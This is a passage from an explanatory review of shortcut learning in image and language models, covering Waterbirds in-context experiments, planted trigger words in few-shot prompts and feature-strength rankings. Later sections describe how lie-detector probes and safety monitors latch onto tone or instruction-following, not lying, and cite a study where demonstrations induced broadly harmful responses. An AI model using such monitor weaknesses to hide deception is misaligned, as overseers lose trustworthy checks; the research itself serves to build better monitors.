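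The Waterbirds networks also had the advantage of pretraining on ImageNet, which may have given them much of their knowledge of birds. Kirichenko and colleagues did not use pretraining in their digit experiments, so it cannot explain all their results. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

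### Learning Waterbirds from examples in context

In the experiments so far, training stored the classification rule in the model's weights. Harutyunyan and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) asked whether a transformer could learn the task from labelled examples in its context without relying on the background. Their transformer had 80 million weights. DINOv2, an existing image model, first converted each photograph into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its content. The transformer took these embeddings as input.

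In the standard method, each training sequence alternates images with their labels. The transformer predicts each label from the image and everything before it. Harutyunyan and colleagues built two million such sequences from the Waterbirds training set, each with up to 512 labelled examples. Within each class, 10% of the examples had the unusual background, about twice the share in the original data.

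The resulting model ignored its context. Its worst-group accuracy was 87.0% with four examples and 84.8% with 512, so the extra examples did not help. This happened because every sequence used the same rule to link images to labels. The transformer could store this rule in its weights and classify each new image without using the examples, which is called in-weights learning. This is the reverse of the Kaitlyn example, since here the weights supplied the answer and the context added little.

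To prevent this, Harutyunyan and colleagues shuffled the 768 positions of the embeddings, using the same order for all images in one sequence and a new random order for the next. If the 12th number in an embedding helps to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, it might move to position 500 in one sequence and position 31 in the next. A fixed rule about the 12th position no longer works, so the transformer has to use the labelled examples to find out which positions matter. With shuffling, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.9% with four examples to 92.6% with 512. Without its stored rule, the model did worse with few examples, but it now learned from its context.

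Shuffling makes the model use the examples but does not train it to rely on the bird rather than the background. In the standard method, the image to classify comes from the same biased data as the examples before it, so the background still predicts the label and the loss does not discourage its use. Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore inserted an extra image, called an intermediate query, after each labelled example. They drew these queries equally from all four groups and calculated the loss only on them. The background matched the label in 90% of the examples but in only half of the queries, which is no better than chance. Each training sequence thus simulated learning from biased data and then being tested on data without the correlation.

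The queries must stay out of the context, or the model could learn from their balanced images. In an ordinary transformer, each token can draw on all earlier tokens through attention. Harutyunyan and colleagues restricted attention so that each query could draw on itself and the labelled examples before it, but no other token could draw on a query. They also numbered the positions as if the queries were absent, so the first query and the second example share a position. A single pass through the sequence then tests the model at every context length from 1 to 512 examples. A single balanced query at the end would have been simpler, but the model would have learned more slowly from the same number of sequences.

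### A harder version and a comparison with other methods

On the original Waterbirds data, the balanced queries made almost no difference once the embeddings were shuffled. DINOv2 had already removed much of the need for them, because its embeddings represent objects more clearly than backgrounds. Using 512 examples, a linear classifier identified the bird type from these embeddings with about 95% accuracy but the background with only about 65%. With ResNet-50 embeddings, the figures were 85% and 81%.

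Harutyunyan and colleagues therefore made a harder version called Waterbirds-severe. They added a fixed vector of 768 numbers to the embedding of every image with one kind of background and subtracted it from the embeddings of the others. The vector had the same magnitude as an average embedding, and this change let a linear classifier identify the background perfectly.

They compared their models with three conventional methods, which they trained from scratch on the examples in each test sequence. The nearest-neighbour method copies the label of the most similar example. The other two train a classifier, one with standard training and the other with GroupDRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 4 and 512 examples.

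| Method | Waterbirds, 4 | Waterbirds, 512 | Severe, 4 | Severe, 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard method | 87.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% | 82.0% |
| Transformer, shuffling | 70.9% | 92.6% | 10.9% | 77.5% |
| Transformer, balanced queries | 87.9% | 86.9% | 82.6% | 82.1% |
| Transformer, shuffling and balanced queries | 68.4% | 92.0% | 61.9% | 90.2% |
| Nearest neighbour | 65.3% | 93.4% | 5.4% | 71.2% |
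| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 88.5% | 6.8% | 75.7% |
| GroupDRO | 64.6% | 91.1% | 7.4% | 86.9% |

With 512 examples from Waterbirds-severe, shuffling and balanced queries together scored 90.2%, compared with 77.5% for shuffling alone and 86.9% for GroupDRO. On the original dataset, the combination did slightly better than GroupDRO and slightly worse than the nearest-neighbour method. The transformer learned its procedure from data, and it matched or exceeded hand-designed methods on this task.

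However, the transformer had more information than the conventional methods, which saw only the examples in one test sequence. It had trained on millions of sequences from the same task, and the results with four examples suggest that this mattered. Four examples usually include no bird on an unusual background, so they give no basis for choosing the bird over the background. With four examples from Waterbirds-severe, the conventional methods scored between 5% and 8%, while the transformer with shuffling and balanced queries scored 61.9%, so it must already have had some knowledge of which feature to ignore. To check whether the model had memorised the embeddings, Harutyunyan and colleagues rotated them at random in the test sequences. Performance did not change, which suggests that the model's advantage does not depend on recognising particular positions in the embeddings.

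The advantage was also smaller in some other tests. On CelebA with 512 examples, the combined method had a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 61.5% for GroupDRO and 49.9% for ordinary training. With a larger transformer of 120 million parameters, it scored 55.5%, and the results varied widely between training runs. Harutyunyan and colleagues suspect that settings chosen for the smaller model did not suit the larger one. On a version of MultiNLI, the combined method scored 87.7% and ordinary training 87.6%, which is well within the variation between runs.

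### Limits on unseen tasks

The transformer trained on Waterbirds could learn some new tasks from examples. When Harutyunyan and colleagues swapped the two labels, its worst-group accuracy fell by only about five points, so it was using the labels in the context. It distinguished pairs of bird species with 99.7% accuracy given 100 examples, and pairs of amphibian and mammal categories with 98.5% accuracy given 512. None of these pairs contained a deliberate spurious correlation.

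The model trained on the original Waterbirds failed when the spurious feature changed. It classified all the majority-group images in Waterbirds-severe correctly and all the minority-group images incorrectly. In another test, where the examples were labeled by background and the bird became the spurious feature, overall accuracy fell to 54.4% and worst-group accuracy to 9.3%. Even when the examples were balanced, so that the bird gave no clue to the background, overall accuracy was only 58.5%. Harutyunyan and colleagues also found that information about the background became harder to recover in the later layers of the transformer. The model appears to have learned to discard the background rather than to detect which feature is spurious.

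A model that sees many different spurious features during training might learn a more general procedure. To test this, the researchers created artificial correlations in iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants and animals. For each sequence, they chose two categories and a random set of positions in the embeddings. In 10% of the examples from each category, they replaced the numbers in those positions with numbers from the other category. They trained on pairs from 191 categories and held back 48 categories for testing.

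Two changes improved the results. One gave the model a label for the spurious feature of each example. The other replaced a quarter of the queries with copies of earlier examples, so that the model could answer by finding the matching example and repeating its label. This encourages the model to develop induction heads, which are transformer components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. With these copies, training typically began to make progress after about 3,000 steps instead of 10,000.

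On the held-back categories with 400 examples, the best version was 99.1% accurate on the minority groups, about the same as GroupDRO. It also transferred to the original Waterbirds, which it had never seen. With 256 examples, its worst-group accuracy there was 92.2%, compared with 89.8% for GroupDRO and 88.1% for ordinary training. But on Waterbirds-severe it scored 2.3%, while GroupDRO scored 78.6% and ordinary training 65.4%. Harutyunyan and colleagues varied the strength of the added background signal and found that the model performed well until the signal reached about 40% of the average size of an embedding. They had tested only one way of creating spurious features, and the model may have specialised in it.

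The training method also needs labels for the spurious feature to balance the queries. Harutyunyan and colleagues argue that such labels are generally needed when all the data come from a single environment, because nothing else distinguishes the core feature from the spurious one. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2024) instead use data from several environments, as Invariant Risk Minimization does. Their model reads unlabelled images from one environment and predicts each image's label from that image and the ones before it. They proved that, without context, the model behaves like one trained in the ordinary way on all the environments together. Given enough images from a training environment, it approaches the best predictor for that environment. For new environments, their guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data arise, and the method needs a series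 of test images from the same environment or a slowly changing one.

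## Meaningless trigger words in few-shot prompts

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models pick up spurious features from a prompt. They added a trigger, a word or sentence irrelevant to the task, to demonstrations with one label, then added the same trigger to test items with the other label. The table shows an example prompt with four demonstrations, using invented film reviews.

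| Part of the prompt | Text | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | A warm and funny film. This is a shortcut. | positive |
| Demonstration 2 | The plot goes nowhere. | negative |
| Demonstration 3 | I would gladly watch it again. This is a shortcut. | positive |
| Demonstration 4 | Two hours of tedium. | negative |
| Test item | The jokes fall flat. This is a shortcut. | (blank) |

The model has to supply the last label. Two rules fit all four demonstrations. The label could match the reviewer's opinion, which is the core feature, or it could be "positive" whenever the added trigger sentence, the spurious feature, is present. The rules give different labels for the test item, and a model that follows the trigger gets it wrong.

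Tang and colleagues tested two sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and four sizes of OPT, a family of open models from Meta. One of their datasets was SST2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. GPT-2 large classified 63.32% of the ordinary SST2 items correctly, but a trigger word lowered its accuracy by 51 points to about 12%. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the trigger must have drawn the model towards the wrong label. The 13-billion-parameter OPT model started at 96.03% and lost 21 points with a trigger word and 34 points with the sentence "This is a shortcut."

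The added text probably did not lower accuracy by changing the meaning of the reviews. This was a concern because the paper identifies the trigger word as "water" in one place and "movie" in another, and "movie" is relevant to a film review. Accuracy on three review datasets changed by between −4.9 and +6.4 points when the trigger was only in the demonstrations, and by less than 4 points when it was only in the test items. Accuracy dropped sharply only when the trigger was in both places, so that the model could link it to a label.

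### Position, repetition and a single planted example

The trigger had the largest effect at the end of the text and the smallest at a random position. At the end, it comes just before the label in every demonstration that contains it, so induction heads, which copy earlier text, could help supply the label. Tang and colleagues did not look for them.

They also varied how many of the eight demonstrations contained the trigger sentence. Accuracy fell more when the sentence was in one demonstration than when it was in four. Even a single occurrence correlates perfectly with one label, because the sentence never appears with the other. That explains why one example can be enough to lower accuracy, but not why it lowered accuracy more than four did.

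Repeating the trigger word within a text increased the drop in accuracy. Using more demonstrations generally reduced it. In tests with two to eight demonstrations, three of the OPT models lost the most accuracy with two, and OPT-13B with four. A writing style could also serve as the trigger, as when Tang and colleagues rewrote texts in Shakespearean or biblical English. A trigger of this kind could more easily arise by accident, since examples from one source may share both a style and a label.

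Selecting demonstrations that gave high accuracy on ordinary validation data did not prevent the effect. This method is unlikely to detect a shortcut, because ordinary items do not contain the trigger.

### Re-tests on newer models

GPT-2 and OPT are now mainly of historical interest. Later studies changed both the cue and the models, so they are not exact replications. Song and colleagues classify trigger words as "lexicon" shortcuts. Their survey lists five other kinds that a model can acquire from demonstrations: concepts, overlap between two texts, the position of information, writing style, and "group dynamics", which includes a tendency to repeat the most common answer in the prompt.

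Chua and Evans (2025) ran the closest modern counterpart in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* They placed a black square beside the right option in a series of easy multiple-choice questions, then beside a possibly wrong option in the test question. They tested this and six other kinds of cue on three reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering: DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The cues generally switched about 10% to 30% of the models' answers to the option they pointed to, although particular cues had little effect on some models. Randomness and small wording changes accounted for switches in only about 1% to 5% of cases.

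Reasoning did not remove the effect, but it sometimes made it visible. When the square changed an answer, the three reasoning models acknowledged its influence 17% to 35% of the time, versus 3% for the best non-reasoning model. In one response, Gemini worked out the right answer but then chose the marked option because it took the demonstrations as a format to follow. This kind of error may come from misunderstanding what the user wants rather than failing to solve the problem.

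Input length is a less conspicuous cue. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, built prompts from the longest examples of one label and the shortest examples of the other. They tested five models with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3 8B, on tasks such as deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With 16 demonstrations, the models did worse on test items whose length did not match the demonstrations of their label. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between the labels was enough to affect a prompted model. Fine-tuning on 200 examples selected in the same way also produced a length bias.

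The length bias generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and strengthened as the number rose to 32. Tang and colleagues found instead that the effect of their trigger sentence weakened between two and eight demonstrations. This difference may arise because a model can recognise a fixed sentence after one occurrence but needs several examples to learn that one label tends to go with longer texts.

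A model can also follow the labels themselves. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) used eight demonstrations of a task where the answer was a category, "dog" or "cat", and all eight had the answer "cat". Six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families then classified at most 12% of dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% with balanced labels. Qwen3-8B still got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", but 0% when all eight were. This is a less clear-cut error than following a trigger, because such a prompt gives some evidence that the answer is always "cat".

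Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of five nonsense words, so the models had no single answer to copy. Four models still assigned 42% to 67% of the probability to those five words and less than 0.2% to "dog". Readings from the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B showed the right answer almost every time, even when all the labels were "cat", but later layers overrode it. The Waterbirds networks similarly extracted the relevant information but failed to use it.

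Much longer prompts do not necessarily solve the problem. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4o and three other models with up to 100 demonstrations. Most of the tasks used artificial data, which forced the models to learn from the prompt. In one task, the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of 0s. On average, accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, and by then instructions made of random words worked nearly as well as real ones.

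When the prompt contained many demonstrations, changing their order or the proportion of each label had little effect on accuracy. But accuracy fell as the test items became less like the demonstrations, especially with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps. De Wynter concludes that models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt. The study did not plant a trigger or include reasoning models, so it supports this general explanation but does not measure the effect of a trigger.

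### Whether larger models are more susceptible

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models are more likely to use shortcuts. In their GPT-2 tests on three review datasets, a trigger word lowered scores by an average of 1 point in the base model and 34 points in the large one. But the base model scored only 50% to 52% on ordinary items, so it had barely learned the task from the demonstrations, and its small drop is poor evidence that it could resist a shortcut. With the sentence trigger on product reviews, the base model lost 43 points and scored 10%.

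The OPT models are a better comparison because all of them could do the tasks. The table shows Tang and colleagues' results averaged over four datasets: SST2, another set of film reviews, product reviews and offensive social media posts.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary items | Drop with word | Drop with sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 84.1% | 8.8 points | 29.6 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 82.7% | 5.4 points | 30.9 points |
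| OPT-6.7B | 86.8% | 9.4 points | 29.5 points |
| OPT-13B | 90.0% | 18.9 points | 32.9 points |

The evidence that model size affects the accuracy drop from the trigger word comes almost entirely from the largest model. The drop from the sentence hardly changes with size, and OPT-13B is still more accurate than OPT-1.3B after it. There is also no simple size trend across the two model families. GPT-2 large is smaller than any of these OPT models, but the trigger word lowered its accuracy on both film-review datasets by more than twice as much as it lowered OPT-13B's.

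Tang and colleagues also reported that susceptibility increased with model size in information extraction, but their OPT results do not support this. In one task, the model had to find a film director's name. They put a marker around the director's name in the demonstrations and around an actor's name in the test item. When the marker was a word, the drop shrank steadily from 15.6 points in OPT-1.3B to 6.6 in OPT-13B. On a second dataset, about flight departure dates, OPT-13B also had the smallest drop with word markers, but only narrowly.

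A drop in percentage points can also exaggerate the effect of model size, because a model that starts with higher accuracy can fall further. In Liu's test, Qwen3-8B had the largest gap of the six models, at 86 points, and the highest accuracy with balanced labels. Five of the six models fell to 0% or 1% when all the labels were "cat", so the larger gap reflects higher starting accuracy rather than a lower score with misleading labels. Chua and Evans avoided this problem by measuring how often a cue changed an answer.

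Song and colleagues nevertheless cite several studies to support the claim that larger models are more prone to shortcuts. They suggest that larger models are better at learning new links between inputs and labels from demonstrations, which would include spurious ones. Schoch and Ji found no consistent relationship between model size and length bias in OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

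*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives stronger evidence for a size effect, though the effect depends on the prompt. The researchers asked models whether one sentence follows from another. "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer", but a model that relies on shared words may answer that it does. The table shows accuracy on such misleading pairs for three sizes of LLaMA2-Chat, an older Meta model. The demonstrations were ordinary examples chosen at random, with no cue deliberately added.

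| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| Three demonstrations | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| No demonstrations, with written reasoning | 46.0% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| Three demonstrations, with written reasoning | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |

With three demonstrations and no reasoning, the largest model did far worse than the smallest, but it did better than the smallest when the demonstrations included reasoning. GPT-4 scored 99.3% in the condition where LLaMA2-Chat-70B scored 3.6%, so more capable models do not always rely more on this shortcut.

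Demonstrations from one narrow area may also change a model's behaviour more widely. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2026) found that 16 such examples led models to give broadly harmful responses 1% to 24% of the time, depending on the model and subject. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably protect them. This supports the view that larger models can generalise more strongly from a prompt, but the test did not involve a trigger word with a misleading label.

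These results do not show that larger models are generally more susceptible. A larger model may pick up more from a few demonstrations, but whether this helps or harms depends on the cue, the task and whether the model reasons before answering.

### Remedies in the prompt

Written reasoning raised accuracy in many, but not all, of Yuan and colleagues' tests. For example, GPT-4's accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs fell from 85.6% to 81.3% when they asked for reasoning without demonstrations. Adding explanations to the demonstrations gives a model more guidance about which features matter. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) compared ordinary demonstrations with two versions that included explanations written by GPT-4o. One explained why the correct label was right. The other gave an argument for every possible label before stating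 the correct one, and the model had to do the same for each test item.

They used eight demonstrations and tested the method on eight datasets designed to differ from the demonstrations in ways that expose superficial rules. The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy on these datasets and its accuracy on two paraphrase datasets, QQP and PAWS. QQP contains ordinary question pairs, while PAWS, one of the eight shifted datasets, contains pairs that share many words but may differ in meaning.

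| Demonstrations | Average of eight shifted datasets | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 72.3% | 83.7% | 65.2% |
| Explanation of the right label | 74.5% | 82.8% | 63.8% |
| Explanation for every label | 77.2% | 78.9% | 70.9% |

Explaining every label raised the average by almost five points, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary question pairs by about the same amount. Word overlap helps on many of these pairs, so relying on it less may lower accuracy on ordinary examples, as with the models fine-tuned on SpuriVerse. Across five models, explaining every label beat both alternatives on six to eight of the shifted datasets, with larger gains for the more capable models. Honda and Oka did not test planted triggers, so their results do not show how much explanations would help in Tang and colleagues' experiment.

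A simple warning can also help. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the tendency to see relationships that the evidence does not support. A reminder to avoid unsupported correlations lowered three GPT models' average ratings in a conspiracy-belief task by 17% to 26%. In a task about communities, the reminder led the models to choose the minority group more often, by roughly 8 to 22 percentage points, which was the study's sign of a weaker illusion. The instruction "Let's think step by step" also reduced the illusion, but the models' conspiracy ratings remained 13.9 percentage points above those of human participants.

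If the user knows which cue is misleading, demonstrations can counteract it. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on data in which length predicted the label, then gave it 16 demonstrations with the opposite relationship. The demonstrations countered the bias without further changing the model's weights. When the cue is unknown, removing one word at a time and measuring the effect on the answer may reveal it. Tang and colleagues found that this method assigned high importance to their trigger words, but they did not develop it into a remedy.

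The prompt format can also matter. Liu found that instruction-trained models had gaps of 52 to 87 points between balanced and single-label demonstrations when the prompt was plain text. Using the model's chat format reduced the gap to 18 points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but the benefit varied between model families.

Some cues point to the right answer, so training a model to ignore cues has a drawback, as do prompt remedies. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to give the same answer with and without a suggestion such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared four versions of this training and tested the models on five other cues, including squares and wrong answers in the demonstrations. For Llama, they measured how often a wrong cue changed an answer that had been right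 without it. The most effective version reduced this rate by 51 percentage points for the trained cue but only 23 points, on average, for the others. The least effective reduced it by 20 points for the trained cue and had almost no effect on the others.

The training cues always came before the question, and the protection was usually weaker when a cue came after the answer options. When the cue was at the end of the prompt, two of the four versions removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong cues. Correct cues also lost influence. In Gemma, correct cues turned wrong answers into right ones less often, and this drop was 1.1 to 1.3 times as large, in percentage points, as the drop in how often wrong cues turned right answers into wrong ones.

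## Which of two equally predictive features a language model follows

Data are underspecified when two rules fit every example equally well. Examples include a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, and a prompt in which a trigger sentence always accompanies praise. Which rule a model follows then depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to favour some rules over others. To find out which rule it follows, researchers test it on cases where the two rules give different answers, such as a cow on sand.

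Image networks given such a choice favour one feature. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) describes experiments in which two features of each image, such as colour and shape, both determined the label. One feature was always much easier to decode from the trained network. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier to decode than texture. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode than it was from an untrained network.

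### Sentiment against punctuation

Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, ran similar tests on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one prompt, every text labelled 1 was a favourable film review and every text labelled 0 was an unfavourable restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the reviewer's opinion or the subject. The test items were favourable restaurant reviews and unfavourable film reviews, for which the two rules predict opposite labels.

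Their measure for a feature h is

h-accuracy = share of test items on which the model's answer matches h

Because the two features disagree on every test item, their h-accuracies add up to 100%, and an h-accuracy of 50% means the model has no preference. In the example, GPT-3 followed opinion on 92.4% of the items and subject on 7.6%.

Si and colleagues tested the base version of GPT-3 and a version that OpenAI trained further to follow instructions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, eight per label, and each comparison of two features used three random sets of demonstrations and 1,200 test items. The table shows how often each model followed the feature that the dataset's labels record, averaged over the alternative features.

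| Feature in the dataset's labels | Alternatives | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in a review | source, length, final punctuation, a keyword, capitals | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Toxicity of a comment | group mentioned, length, capitals | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | source, shared words, length, negation | 31.9% | 66.1% |
| Yes or no answer to a question | question word, shared words, question structure, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |

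When opinion competed with the final punctuation mark (an exclamation mark or a full stop), the base model followed opinion 98.3% of the time and the instruction-trained model 99.1%. Simplicity bias does not explain this result, because few rules are simpler than checking the last character. Familiarity may explain it better. Si and colleagues suggest that in-context learning works partly by recognising a task the model already knows, and sorting reviews by opinion is far more common than sorting them by punctuation.

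Tang and colleagues' trigger experiments are consistent with this. When a trigger word pointed to the wrong answer, OPT-13B still mostly followed opinion, whereas GPT-2 large mostly followed the trigger. GPT-2 large had barely managed the task without a trigger.

The base model's low scores on sentence pairs may not reflect a preference for the shallower cue. When Si and colleagues replaced half the demonstrations with examples whose labels matched implication but not that cue, the model still followed implication only 53.2% of the time. It probably could not judge implication well enough to use it, so it could rely only on the shallower cue.

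They also tried to steer the models towards the alternative features. They used meaningful label words ("movie" and "food" instead of 1 and 0), an instruction naming the feature, a one-line explanation in each demonstration, or a set of demonstrations where half showed which feature determined the label. The table shows the average change in how often the models followed the alternative feature.

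| Prompt | Base model | Instruction-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Meaningful label words | +15.6 points | +24.4 points |
| Instruction | −2.4 points | +24.2 points |
| Explanations | +14.3 points | +33.8 points |
| Half the demonstrations settle the question | +18.6 points | +21.1 points |

The results behind these averages varied widely between features. An instruction to classify by topic made the instruction-trained model follow subject instead of opinion on 98.9% of the film and restaurant reviews, and label words raised this to 99.5%. The model was much harder to steer towards punctuation. Even when eight of the 16 demonstrations showed that the label depended on punctuation and not opinion, the model followed punctuation on only 2.0% of test items. An instruction raised this to about 15%, and explanations to 49.5%. When the feature was shared words between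 two sentences, label words and instructions slightly lowered the model's use of it, perhaps because models find overlap hard to recognise.

Si and colleagues ran these tests in January 2023, on two versions of one model, and could not explain how training produces the preferences. Their exact figures are now out of date. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 published findings on 20 newer language models and found that 44% had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened.

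### A preference that changes during training

A single model's preference can also be unstable. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts of simple arithmetic problems whose answers run 1, 2, 3. When the next question is 68 − 60, a model that does the arithmetic answers 8, and one that continues the sequence answers 4. They gave these prompts to successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo3-32B, an open model.

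After 2.17 trillion tokens of training, the model got 81% of the test questions right. After 2.19 trillion it got none right, and after 2.21 trillion it got 81.7% right. The swings do not reflect a general loss of ability, because the model's scores on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout training. They also do not come from fluctuations between training steps, because one further step barely changed the model's answers. Averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

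Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow procedures compete for limited capacity in the network, and that recent training data influence which one prevails. In a small test, they identified data that had favoured either the sums or the sequence in the original run, then continued training on one kind or the other. Each kind of data made the model follow the expected procedure more consistently. A preference measured in a released model may therefore depend partly on when its developers stopped training.

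### A strength score for each feature

Si and colleagues always tested a dataset's standard feature against an alternative, so their results do not rank the alternatives against one another. A 2026 study of feature strength tested 37 features of text against one another, mainly in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. The features included the language of a passage, whether it contains code, its tone, whether it makes false claims, and marks inserted into the text, such as a random string of characters.

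One contest set language against code. The researchers trained a classifier on two cells of a grid and tested it on the other two.

| | Code | Prose |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | training, class X | test |
| English | test | training, class Y |

The fine-tuned model classified text by its language, putting Spanish prose in class X and English code in class Y. A classifier that had learned to recognise code would have done the opposite.

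The researchers measured how firmly a classifier follows a feature by the log-odds, in nats, of the answer that the feature predicts. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of that answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives Spanish prose a 95% probability of class X and English code a 90% probability of class Y, and that these are the classes language predicts. The log-odds are 2.94 and 2.20, so the classifier favours language over code by their average, 2.57 nats. A negative average would mean that it favours code.

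The 37 features form 666 pairs, of which the researchers could build 663. They ran each pair in both directions (for example, also training on Spanish prose against English code), for a total of 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each one had the intended features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics.

The researchers then gave each feature a single number, its strength, chosen so that

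predicted margin = strength of one feature − strength of the other

Feature strengths are similar to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. If language beats code by 5 nats and code beats lying by 4, language should beat lying by 9. Only the gaps matter, because adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction.

The researchers tested the scores by leaving out each pair in turn, refitting the scores to the remaining pairs, and predicting the omitted pair's result. They did this for two kinds of classifier, the fine-tuned language model itself and a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input while the model's weights stay fixed.

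| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prediction of the winner | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Match between predicted and measured margins (1 is perfect) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| If A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time, and topic 50%, so neither explains these figures. The ranking was also similar in other models. On a sample of 100 pairs, the probe rankings of four larger models from three families correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with that of Qwen3-1.7B. For fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.82 to 0.92.

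The researchers warn against relying too heavily on the details. A human designed the experiments, but an automated AI system carried out much of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. They describe the project as slightly less rigorous than a mid-programme update from a training scheme for AI safety researchers. They think at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but that the overall story has about an 80% chance of being right. They are most concerned about the process that generated the passages, which they only spot-checked.

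### Lying as a weak feature

Language and leetspeak, a spelling style that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. People who build monitors for AI systems often want to detect these weaker features. If their training examples of lying also share a tone or format, the monitor may learn to detect the tone or format instead.

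In one test of tone against accuracy, the classifier learned from emotional passages full of falsehoods and flat passages that were accurate. It was then given a flat passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that engines beneath the Atlantic cause the tides. It classified this passage with the flat, accurate ones by 5.6 nats, a probability of about 99.6%. Making the losing feature more extreme, as this passage did with falsehood, moved fine-tuned classifiers towards that feature by 3.7 nats on average but moved probes by only 0.22.

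In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, all these safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a lot and the others less.

Separate work on lie detectors supports the concern. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes that earlier researchers had trained to tell a model's true statements from its false ones. In one test, a prompt asked for a sum and required the answer in square brackets. The true answer broke this format rule, while the false answer followed it. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

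On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.03 and 0.39. They had apparently learned to detect whether the model was following instructions, which usually coincides with honesty in their training data. The exception scored 0.96 but ranked answers backwards on another test.

von Klinski and colleagues then took the training recipe of a probe that had scored 0.11 and added another topic and, more importantly, questions for which the prompt demanded the wrong answer. In those examples the false answer was the obedient one. The new probe scored 1.00 on the format test, which is unsurprising because its training data targeted that confusion. It also improved from 0.89 to 0.98 on a test the data did not imitate, where the prompt assigned the model a persona such as a flat-earther.

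Lying can thus be detectable even when it is a weak feature. The model's activations contained enough information to separate true from false, just as the Waterbirds networks could recognise the bird, but a probe used that information reliably only when the training data ruled out the stronger cue.

### Changing the winner

The most direct way to favour a weak feature is to tell the model which feature matters. The feature-strength researchers added an instruction to the training prompt, such as to classify passages by how many specific figures they contain. When a fine-tuned classifier had favoured the other feature, the instruction usually moved the result towards the named one. At 27 billion parameters, this worked even when the named feature was lying. The method resembles inoculation prompting, which names an unwanted trait during training so that the model does not adopt it, but here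 the instruction named the feature the model was meant to learn.

Naming the feature in the instruction had almost no effect on probes, even though the instruction came before the passage. The instruction changed the model's answer but hardly changed its activations on the passage, which were the only activations the probes could use.

Another remedy is to add training examples that separate the two features. If the features are language and code, for example, one could add English code labelled as code, leaving only Spanish prose for the test. Across all the feature pairs, training on a third combination moved nearly every result 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature, and the classifier got the fourth combination right in 69% of cases. The method generally failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7 nats, or odds of about 330,000 to 1. Most of the failures involved lying and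 the other safety-related features. When smaller numbers of counterexamples were added, the effect depended on their number rather than their share of the training set.

In some cases, the feature the model learned depended on the direction of the correlation, which contradicts the idea that each feature has one fixed strength. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it learned mood, but it learned confidence when they paired confidence with sadness and hedging with happiness. Reversing the pairing of sycophancy and hedging also changed which one the model learned. Such reversals usually involved features that the model represents in related ways, though many related pairs did not reverse, and the researchers could not find the cause. The reversals almost never occurred with probes.

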